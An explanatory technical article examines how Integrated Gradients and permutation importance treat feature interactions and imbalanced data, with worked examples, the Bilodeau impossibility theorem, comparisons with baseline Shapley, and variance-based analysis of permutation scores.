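# How Integrated Gradients and permutation importance handle feature interactions and imbalanced data

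## What do the two methods compute, and what would count as a failure?

Feature importance methods give each input variable of a machine-learning model a number that people interpret as how much that input matters. Engineers use these numbers to debug a model or choose which inputs to keep, and scientists use them to guess which variables drive the thing they study. Integrated Gradients (IG) and permutation importance are two widely used examples. People complain that both methods fail to capture nonlinear interactions between inputs, and that their rankings become inconsistent when the data are imbalanced. Each complaint combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

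A trained model $f$ takes a row of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each of $d$ features (such as age, income and loan size), and outputs a single number $f(x)$, such as the estimated probability that a loan applicant will default. A local score describes one prediction, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to an estimated probability of 0.8. A global score describes which features the model needs to predict well across a whole dataset. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) draws this distinction and adds that importance has no ground truth, so anyone who wants a score has to pick a definition first. IG and permutation importance use very different definitions.

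### Integrated Gradients

The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed, is the obvious local score for a neural network, but it can miss a feature's effect where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, illustrates this with a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

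IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "no information", and the score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature $j$ along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the flat-topped example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

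A computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, though their highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The property that does most of the work in arguments about IG is completeness:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_j(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. It also provides a check on the arithmetic. If the scores do not add up to the difference, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points. For example, let $f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$, with input $(2, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output goes from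 0 to 7. Feature 1 has an average gradient of 2 over a distance of 2, so its score is 4. Feature 2 has a constant gradient of 3 over a distance of 1, so its score is 3.

Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a decent reason, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such uniqueness result depends on a family of methods chosen in advance, so the choice of a straight line remains an assumption.

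The baseline is a bigger assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as an all-black image or, for text, an all-zero vector in place of each word. A near-zero output alone is not enough, since someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score hit zero, and the attribution scores would then partly reflect the alteration. Tables of ages and incomes have no equivalent of the black image, so people use zeros or column averages. In the example above, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ changes the scores from 4 and 3 to 0 and 3, which reverses the order of the two features even though the model and input are the same.

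Integrated Gradients scores features for one prediction at a time. To rank features over a dataset of $n$ rows, people usually average the absolute scores, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\mathrm{IG}_j(x^{(i)})|$, where $x^{(i)}$ is row $i$. Without the absolute value, a feature that scores $+4$ for half the rows and $-4$ for the rest would average to zero.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance starts at the global end. It needs a dataset with known answers, or labels, $y_i$, and a loss $L$, which measures how bad a prediction is given the true answer. The procedure is short:

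1. Run the model on the dataset and record the average loss.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the rows, leaving every other column and the labels alone.
3. Run the same model again, without retraining, and record the new average loss.
4. Subtract the old loss from the new one, ideally after averaging over several shuffles.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x^{(i)}_{j \leftarrow \pi})\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x^{(i)})\big),$$

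where $x^{(i)}_{j \leftarrow \pi}$ is row $i$ with its $j$-th value replaced by the one the shuffle $\pi$ dealt it. The column keeps exactly the same values in the same proportions. It loses its connection to the label and, less obviously, its connection to the other features.

Permutation importance goes back to Breiman's 2001 paper *Random Forests*, where the model is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows. To measure a feature's importance, Breiman shuffled its values within the rows that each tree had not seen, then reported the percentage rise in misclassifications. One of his datasets held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, with party as the label. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only that vote did about as well as one that used all 16. Breiman presented the procedure as a start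 on understanding "the interaction of variables", though later critics complained that it cannot handle interactions.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018; journal version 2019) extends permutation importance beyond trees to any fixed model. It divides the two losses instead of subtracting them, so a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. (For a single model, the ratio and the difference rank features identically, because the denominator is the same for every feature.) It also replaces the single random shuffle with an average over every pairing of one row's feature value with another row's remaining data, so the result no longer depends on a random draw. For 1,000 rows this takes 999,000 evaluations, so the paper also gives a version that needs fewer, which swaps values between two halves of the dataset.

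IG needs neither labels nor a loss. It does need gradients, so it is useless on an ordinary decision tree, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) note in *Null importance* that an IG score depends only on the model, the input and the baseline; the dataset matters when someone chooses which rows to average the scores over.

The two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the true label is exactly $x_1$, and a badly trained model computes $x_1 + 5z$, where $z$ is pure noise. IG gives $z$ large scores, because the output really does swing with it. Permutation importance gives $z$ zero on average, because shuffled noise does no more harm than the original noise. (Hybrids exist. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *FairFS*, average the gradient of the loss along a path instead of the gradient of the output, and so need labels after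 all.)

A third method, SHAP, is a common point of comparison. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's SHAP score for one prediction as the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. These scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

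### Interactions, rare classes and skewed features

An interaction is a part of the output that depends on two features together and that no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce. The product $x_1 x_2$ contains one, because raising $x_1$ by one raises the output by $x_2$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has only main effects, which are parts of the output that depend on one feature alone. Raising $x_1$ by one raises this sum by one, whatever the value of $x_2$. A function can be nonlinear without an interaction, as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is.

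How much of an output counts as interaction depends on the reference point. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work this out for models with a product term. For a baseline $b = (b_1, b_2)$, the plain product splits as

$$x_1x_2 = b_1b_2 + b_2(x_1 - b_1) + b_1(x_2 - b_2) + (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2),$$

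a constant, two main effects and an interaction. With $b = (0,0)$ everything except the last term vanishes and the product is pure interaction. With $b = (1,1)$ and input $(3,2)$, the output of 6 splits into a constant of 1, main effects of 2 and 1, and an interaction of 2. So "how much of this is interaction?" has no answer until someone fixes the reference, although no choice of reference makes the interaction term disappear for every input.

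"Imbalanced data" also covers two things that people confuse. Class imbalance means that one value of the label is much rarer than the other, as with the clicks in Wang and colleagues' advertising data or the frost events in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025). A skewed feature is an input column that nearly always takes one value or has a long tail, such as a yes/no field for a rare disease. Either can occur without the other. A rare label affects permutation importance through the loss, and affects IG only through what the model learned and which rows enter the average. A rare feature value affects permutation importance through the shuffle, because most swaps replace a value with an identical one, and affects IG through the distance from the baseline.

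### Three claims about interactions

Papers disagree on whether these scores capture interactions. *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records* (2019) lists an "inability to handle variable interactions" as a downside of permutation importance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) makes nearly the opposite objection, that the score includes a feature's interactions along with its main effect, so the scores do not add up to the total drop in performance. For IG, Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features", but they did not say what addressing them would involve.

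The most damaging failure would be a score of zero for a feature that affects the output only in combination with another. An engineer who prunes low-scoring features would then delete something the model needs. One can test for this by scoring the features of a model with a known interaction and checking whether the interacting features score zero.

A milder claim is that the score does not separate interactions from main effects. A score of 5 could come entirely from a main effect, entirely from interactions, or from any mix of the two. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with a constructed credit example. SHAP and permutation importance both assigned importance to the length of an applicant's credit history, but neither showed that nearly all of that importance came from an interaction.

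Another claim is that a feature's score does not identify which other feature it interacts with. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and neither method outputs a number for any of them. A method can have this limitation, and also blend interactions with main effects, while still giving every interacting feature a substantial score. This would explain why the health-records paper and the 2021 survey describe the same method so differently.

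### Three claims about inconsistency

Inconsistency, in the sense of the complaint, means that a single method's ranking changes when it arguably should not. Disagreement between two different methods does not count, because they measure different things and there is no reason to expect the same order from both. For example, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) trains a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals and compares permutation importance with a method that retrains the model without each feature in turn. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days elapsed are in the top six on both lists, but in different orders.

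The feature ranking might change with the baseline or with how the features are coded. The change in scores from 4 and 3 to 0 and 3 shows that the baseline can reorder features for a single prediction, but whether it does so across realistic datasets has to be tested. Wang and colleagues argue that when one class is rare, both of the usual baselines, zero and the mean, bias the estimates. Coding matters because, with a zero baseline, a feature whose value is 0 equals its baseline and scores exactly zero. Switching a yes/no feature from no = 0 to yes = 0 therefore changes which rows contribute to its average.

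The permutation ranking might also change with the data sample or the error metric. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and predicts perfectly. The features are independent, with $x_1$ equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_2$ equal to 10 in 2% of rows and 0 otherwise. Under squared error, the permutation scores average 2 for $x_1$ and 3.92 for $x_2$. Under absolute error, they average 1 and 0.39, which reverses the order. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his colleague Adele Cutler withdrew the original misclassification measure in 2003 because they found it too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

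Finally, retraining the model might change the ranking. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, so the most important variable in one model may matter little in another. Each ranking may still describe its own model correctly. Whether this counts as a failure of the score depends on whether the analyst wanted to learn about one particular model or about the process that produced the data.

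## What does Integrated Gradients do with an interaction?

With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the product $f = x_1x_2$ contains an interaction and nothing else, which makes it the cleanest test for Integrated Gradients (IG). A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the two features have the values $\alpha x_1$ and $\alpha x_2$. The gradient for feature 1 is the current value of feature 2, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = x_1\int_0^1 \alpha x_2\,d\alpha = \frac{x_1x_2}{2}.$$

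Feature 2 gets the other half by the same calculation. At the input $(3,2)$ the output is 6 and each feature scores 3. An engineer who prunes low-scoring features would keep both, so the most damaging version of the complaint fails for this function. IG captures the interaction because it moves both features together. Moving feature 1 from 0 to 3 while feature 2 stayed at 0 would not change the output.

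A baseline other than zero turns part of the product into main effects. In the earlier decomposition, with baseline $(1,1)$ and input $(3,2)$, the main effects are 2 and 1 and the interaction is 2. IG gives each feature its main effect plus half of the interaction, so the user sees only the totals, 3 and 2.

The split is no longer equal when one feature enters with a higher power. For $f = x_1^a x_2^b$ with a zero baseline and positive whole-number powers,

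$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = x_1\int_0^1 a(\alpha x_1)^{a-1}(\alpha x_2)^b\,d\alpha = a\,x_1^a x_2^b\int_0^1 \alpha^{a+b-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{a}{a+b}\,x_1^a x_2^b .$$

Feature 1 gets the share $a/(a+b)$ and feature 2 gets $b/(a+b)$. In $x_1x_2^2$, for example, feature 2 gets two thirds of the output.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* derives this rule for any number of features, using each feature's distance from the baseline instead of its value. Many smooth functions equal their Taylor series, an endless sum of such power terms around the baseline. For these functions, the paper proves that IG is the only method that divides every power term by this rule and whose scores for the Taylor sum approach its scores for the full function as more terms are added. Networks with kinks have no such series, but the paper shows that if each kink is replaced with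 a smooth curve, the IG scores approach those of the original network as the curves get sharper, unless the path runs along a kink.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe a whole family of methods in this way. Given a baseline, a function splits uniquely into one piece for each group of features, and each piece is a pure interaction of that group (or a main effect, for a group of one). A method that outputs one number per feature then needs a policy for dividing each piece among the group's members. Under IG's policy the interaction of features 1 and 2 ends up inside both features' scores, mixed with everything else those features do. (Integrated Hessians, a later method, applies IG twice to give each pair a number of its own.)

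### Different functions with the same scores

At the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5 for both the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, although only the product has an interaction. Both functions output 1 at this input. Setting feature 1 to 0 lowers the product to 0 but the average only to 0.5, and nobody could predict this difference from the scores.

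Four evaluations of the model settle the matter. The quantity

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

is 1 for the product and 0 for the average. It is the size of the pair's piece in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's decomposition.

IG scores from several inputs also carry some of this information. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, then feature 1's score is $f_1(x_1) - f_1(x'_1)$, which depends on feature 1 alone. In the product, feature 1 at the value 1 scores 0.5 when feature 2 is 1, and 0 when feature 2 is 0. So if two rows have the same value of a feature and the same baseline but different scores for that feature, the model must contain an interaction. Conversely, if every feature's score depended only on its own value at every possible input, completeness would make the output a sum of single-feature functions. An analyst who plots a feature's scores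 against its values row by row can therefore see signs of an interaction as vertical scatter, which is lost when the scores are averaged into one global number.

### Zero scores for features that matter

The product is a friendly example because its gradients never change sign on the way from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Take instead

$$f = x_1x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 .$$

The gradient for feature 1 is $x_2 - \tfrac12$. Along the path it rises steadily from $-\tfrac12$ to $+\tfrac12$, so its average is zero and feature 1 scores 0. Feature 2 scores 0.5, the whole difference in output. Yet setting feature 1 to 0 moves the output from 0.5 to 0, so someone who dropped feature 1 because of its score would lose the entire effect.

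This example needs some tuning. If the coefficient $\tfrac12$ becomes $c$, the score becomes $0.5 - c$, which is zero for only one value of $c$. Exclusive-or needs no tuning. The smooth function

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

equals 1 when exactly one of two yes/no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline and input $(1,1)$, the output starts at 0, rises to 0.5 halfway along the path, and falls back to 0. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to zero, and since the features play identical roles, both must be zero. Changing either feature alone would flip the output from 0 to 1.

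Moving the baseline to $(0.5, 0.5)$ removes the zeros:

| Input | Output | IG scores, baseline $(0,0)$ | IG scores, baseline $(0.5,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |

At $(1,1)$, the new path covers only the second half of the old one, where the gradients keep the same sign, so nothing cancels. In the row for $(1,0)$, feature 2 scores 0 under the zero baseline only because its value equals the baseline, even though changing it would also flip the output.

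If the four inputs are equally common, both features have an average absolute score of 0.25 under either baseline, so neither would be lost in a global ranking, though rare feature values change this. Absolute values only partly solve the problem, because any cancellation along a row's path happens before the absolute value is taken.

A feature can also score zero without cancellation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1,3)$. Feature 1 is smaller all along the path, so the output equals feature 1. Feature 1 therefore scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0, even though setting feature 2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

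Raskutti and colleagues state that if the model ignores a feature along the path, the feature's score is still zero, and so is any average of its absolute scores over rows where this holds. A zero score or average doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, because derivatives of opposite sign can cancel along the path. Raskutti and colleagues give the same one-way guarantee for Shapley values. They note that the papers introducing one causal version of Shapley values neither rule out cancellation nor show that it is frequent.

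Sundararajan and colleagues give a partial converse. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. This follows from completeness, since every other feature scores zero. The guarantee no longer holds when two or more features differ, which is when interactions matter.

People do rely on the false converse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2021), who computed Shapley values for the rules that decide which patients may enrol in cancer trials. They took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment changes patients' risk. A near-zero value does not establish that relaxing the rule is safe, though it may be.

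### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much broader negative result that covers every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Completeness is defined as before, except that when the baseline consists of many points, as in SHAP, the average output over those points replaces the single baseline output. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

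The user in their set-up wants to know how the output depends on one feature near a particular input. Perhaps the output rises with income there, or perhaps it falls. The user sees the scores and picks one of the two answers. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer when the output is in fact rising, for the worst such model, and $q$ the same probability when it is falling. Under two assumptions the theorem gives

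$$p + q \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin achieves $p = q = 0.5$, so the scores guarantee nothing better than a coin toss.

One assumption is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. This nearly always holds, since people choose baselines that are far from any real input, such as a black image. The other is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either candidate behaviour near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) satisfy this if they are large enough, because they can reproduce any such piecewise linear function. Linear models do not satisfy it, and their scores do reveal the behaviour.

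The proof's construction can be shown with one feature, an input of $x = 1$, a baseline of 0, and a user who cares about the range from 0.8 to 1.2. In that range, model A equals $x$ and model B equals $2 - x$, so A rises and B falls, and both output 1 at the input. A straight line then extends each model back to the baseline, with its slope chosen so that the output at 0 is also 1. With only one feature, completeness makes the IG score $f(1) - f(0)$, which is zero for both models. Ending the lines at an output of $1 - \varphi$ instead makes both scores equal any other chosen number $\varphi$. A user who sees only the score therefore cannot tell A from B. The same construction can also give models that behave identically near the input any chosen scores.

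These models contain no interactions, and every counterexample in the general proof is also a sum of single-feature functions. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against using IG to answer local questions, but it is not evidence that IG handles interactions badly. The problem comes from nonlinearity between the input and a distant baseline, and it can arise in a model with only one feature.

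Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In algorithmic recourse, someone such as a loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, like their credit score, to get a better decision. In spurious feature detection, an engineer wants to know whether the output depends at all on something that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the second question correctly because it measures the model's behaviour only at the input. IG averages gradients over the whole path, which is a disadvantage here, although it helped on the flat-topped function where the plain gradient failed.

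The bound concerns the worst model in the class, so the methods could do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. At 20 test inputs, they moved features one at a time by up to 10% of their range and compared the actual changes in output with the scores. IG and SHAP came out close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. IG generally did worse with a baseline of feature means than with one of feature minimums.

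They also report a calculation for very simple models, $f = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, in which a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. That result requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from its statement. For $n = 2$, input 1 and a single baseline at 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, IG has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The experiments are better evidence than this calculation of how often IG gives misleading scores.

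The proposed alternative is to run the model many times near the input. This works because it directly measures the nearby outputs that the question is about. Suppose the output is 0 at the input and never changes faster than the feature does, and an engineer wants to detect any rise of 0.01 or more as the feature increases by up to 0.05. Five evaluations, at steps of 0.01, will always detect it, because if the output reaches 0.01 anywhere in the range, it must be above zero at the nearest of the five points.

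The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when features can act together. Covering ten features with the same grid takes $5^{10}$ evaluations, almost ten million. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random evaluations would catch such a change more than 90% of the time, but they assume that the change is not confined to a corner of the tested region, where random points rarely land. They acknowledge that brute force may be inefficient, but more evaluations bring the user closer to the right answer, whereas computing the IG integral more precisely does not.

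### Dividing a difference

A good defense of IG is that Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to divide the difference between two outputs among the features, not to predict what happens when one feature changes. They point out that IG corresponds to a cost-sharing rule from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974, which splits the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands. They see completeness as most useful when the output is a quantity people care about, such as an insurance premium. If a customer's premium is 200 dollars above the reference premium, the scores divide those 200 dollars among the features.

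IG divides the output difference among the features exactly, even in awkward cases. For $x_1x_2 - x_1/2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores of 0 and 0.5 add up to the difference of 0.5. No method could do this and also report what happens when each feature is removed. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two removal effects add up to 2, while the output difference is only 1. When features interact like this, a user has to choose between scores that add up to the output difference and scores that equal removal effects.

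That justifies IG's arithmetic but not the way people often use it. An engineer debugging a model usually wants to know what would change if a feature changed. Even when the goal is to divide a difference, completeness doesn't determine how to split an interaction between features, since $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$ both add up to 1.

Baseline Shapley is the natural alternative to IG. Like SHAP, it averages a feature's effect over every order, but each step switches one feature from its baseline value to its input value. For the product at $(1,1)$, the output rises by 1 only when the second feature is switched. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each averages 0.5, the same as under IG.

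Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for every smooth sum of single-feature functions, every plain product of features, and therefore sums of the two, whatever the baseline. Hama and colleagues extend this result to products in which every feature passes through the same function, such as $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$, once the features are rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. They call these interactions "still quite special" because swapping the features leaves the product unchanged.

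In other cases, the two methods give different attributions. Hama and colleagues explain why using a cube with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. Baseline Shapley uses the model's output only at the corners, where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. IG uses the gradient only along the diagonal from the baseline to the input. For $x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, baseline Shapley attributes half of the output to each feature, while IG attributes one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$.

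*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gives a more extreme example, $x_1^{100}x_2$, again with a zero baseline. IG gives feature 1 a share of 100/101, and Shapley gives it half. The paper calls the equal split naive because feature 1 is multiplied in a hundred times. That is reasonable for a continuous feature. But if both features are yes/no fields coded as 0 or 1, $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ give identical predictions for every possible row, and IG still splits the first 100 to 1 and the second evenly. The attributions differ only because of values such as 0.5, which the features never take. This is a real argument for baseline Shapley on tables full of yes/no fields.

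Sundararajan and colleagues have the opposite worry, that Shapley's corners, which combine some features from the input with others from the baseline, may look nothing like the data the network trained on. IG also needs less computation. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ corners, over a million for 20 features, so users of Shapley values on larger inputs have to sample.

The choice between Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows from a formula with eight features and several kinds of interaction, including $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4^2$ and $\max(x_5,x_6)$. They fitted a ReLU network to the data and compared the two methods at 100 inputs. The methods differed on the fitted network, even for $x_1$, where they would agree exactly on the true formula. But the gaps were not much larger than the gaps on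 the formula itself, and Feng and colleagues judged them "not excessively big". They recommend baseline Shapley, mainly because it also works on decision trees.

Switching to baseline Shapley would not remove all the zeros either. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, it gives each feature 0.5, where IG gives feature 2 nothing, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. But in exclusive-or at $(1,1)$, changing feature 1 first adds 1 and changing it second subtracts 1, so its average is zero. Feature 1 also scores zero in $x_1x_2 - x_1/2$, where its changes are $-0.5$ and $+0.5$.

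## What does permutation importance do with an interaction?

Integrated Gradients (IG) and baseline Shapley both give each feature of exclusive-or a score of zero at the input $(1,1)$, while permutation importance gives both features a high score. Suppose each yes/no feature is a fair coin flip and the model predicts the label perfectly. Shuffling feature 1 changes its value in about half the rows, which flips the predictions for those rows and raises the error rate from 0 to 50%. Feature 2 gets the same score. Neither feature carries any information about the label on its own, since the label is 1 half the time whatever value that feature takes. Ewald and colleagues use this example to show that such a feature can still score above zero.

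The score is high because the shuffle breaks feature 1's connection to feature 2 as well as its connection to the label. SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, explain that permuting any feature destroys every interaction it takes part in, so its score includes the importance of all those interactions. Under some conditions, one can calculate exactly how much each interaction adds.

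### The score as twice a variance

Suppose the label is $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero whatever the feature values. Suppose too that the model has learned $f$ exactly, that the features are independent of one another, and that the loss is squared error. Let $X'$ be the row $X$ with feature $j$ replaced by a fresh, independent value, which is what a shuffle amounts to in a large dataset. Then

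$$\mathrm{PI}_j = E\big[(Y - f(X'))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[(f(X) - f(X'))^2\big].$$

*Grouped variable importance with random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2014) gives the short proof. The error after shuffling is the noise plus $f(X) - f(X')$. Its square has three terms: the squared noise, which the subtraction removes; a cross term, which averages to zero; and the squared difference on the right-hand side.

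Now hold every other feature fixed. Feature $j$ has one value in $X$ and another in $X'$, and the two are independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two independent draws of anything is twice its variance, so

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ means all the features except $j$. The expectation on the right measures how much the output still varies once all the other features are known. It is also the extra squared error that someone would incur by dropping feature $j$ and making the best possible prediction from the rest. Specialists in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a system's output, call it the unnormalised total Sobol index. Dividing it by the variance of the label gives the total Sobol index, which is a share between 0 and 1.

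The factor of 2 arises because shuffling makes the model rely on a wrong value, which is worse than having no value and guessing the average. Some software leaves the factor out. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, compared four popular packages and found three different definitions of permutation importance. As the data grow, Breiman's original version and the one in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, approach twice the index when features are independent. A version in the R package randomForestSRC approaches the index itself, because it averages a row's prediction over many trees, each with its own shuffle, before calculating the error. The ranking is the same, but comparing the sizes of scores from two packages requires checking which version each one uses.

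To see where interactions enter, split $f$ into a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S).$$

Here $S$ runs over every group of features, from the empty group (the constant) to all of them at once, and $x_S$ holds the values of the features in the group. The earlier decompositions measured everything from a fixed baseline. This one measures from averages, so each piece must average zero when any one of its features varies and the others stay fixed. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, call a similar condition "strictly centered". With independent features the pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Pieces that do not contain feature $j$ are identical before and after the shuffle, so they cancel, which leaves

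$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\sum_{S \ni j} \mathrm{Var}(f_S),$$

a sum over every group of features $S$ that includes $j$. The main effect counts in full, and so does every interaction.

Variances cannot be negative, so the terms in this sum cannot cancel. Under these conditions, a feature scores zero only if the output doesn't depend on it, which IG does not guarantee. For example, feature 1 in $x_1x_2 - x_1/2$ had an IG score of 0 at $(1,1)$. If both features are fair coin flips, the permutation scores are 0.125 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2, so pruning only the features with zero scores would keep both.

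### Counting an interaction twice

Under the same formula, a model with only main effects and a model with only an interaction can have the same scores, so we can't always tell them apart by their scores. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). In the model $x_1 + x_2$, each main effect has a variance of 1, so each feature scores 2. In the model $x_1x_2$, the main effects are zero and the interaction has a variance of 1. The interaction counts toward both features, so each again scores 2.

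The totals are misleading as well. Both sets of scores add up to 4, although the sum has a variance of 2 and the product has a variance of 1. The product's interaction counts once for each feature in it, so an interaction among three features would count three times.

In its slides, SLDS LMU illustrates this with $y = x_1x_2 + x_3$ plus noise, where each feature is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. All three features get the same score, although $x_3$ alone contributes as much to the prediction as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do jointly. SLDS LMU concludes that the method does not attribute performance fairly. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to divide the model's performance among the features. But equal scores are correct if the aim is to measure the damage from losing one feature, because losing $x_1$ damages the product as much as losing $x_3$ damages the other term.

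### Shuffling two features together

Applying the same permutation to both columns distinguishes the sum from the product. Each pair of values stays together but moves to another row. Gregorutti and colleagues define the resulting joint score for groups of any size. If a group contributes to the output separately from all other features, its joint score is twice the variance of its contribution, by the same argument as before. In the two-feature models, the group contains every feature, so the joint score is twice the variance of the output.

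| Model | Shuffle $x_1$ | Shuffle $x_2$ | Shuffle both | Single scores added, minus joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the product, shuffling one feature raises the error as much as shuffling both. The last column equals twice the variance of the interaction because the sum of the single scores includes the interaction twice, while the joint score includes it once.

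*Permutation importance of feature interaction*, a post on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, reaches the same test with school algebra. It uses AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. If $\mathrm{AUC}_i$ is the value after shuffling feature $i$ and $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ the value after shuffling both, the importance of the interaction is

$$\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_i - \mathrm{AUC}_j + \mathrm{AUC}_{ij}.$$

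The post adds that interactions with other features cancel out. That is true of an interaction between feature $i$ and some third feature, but not of one that involves $i$, $j$ and the third feature at once. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal features, every pair has a gap of 2, even though no pair has an interaction of its own. The gap therefore measures everything in which two features take part together. (Testing every pair also becomes slow when there are hundreds of features, as a reply to the post points out.)

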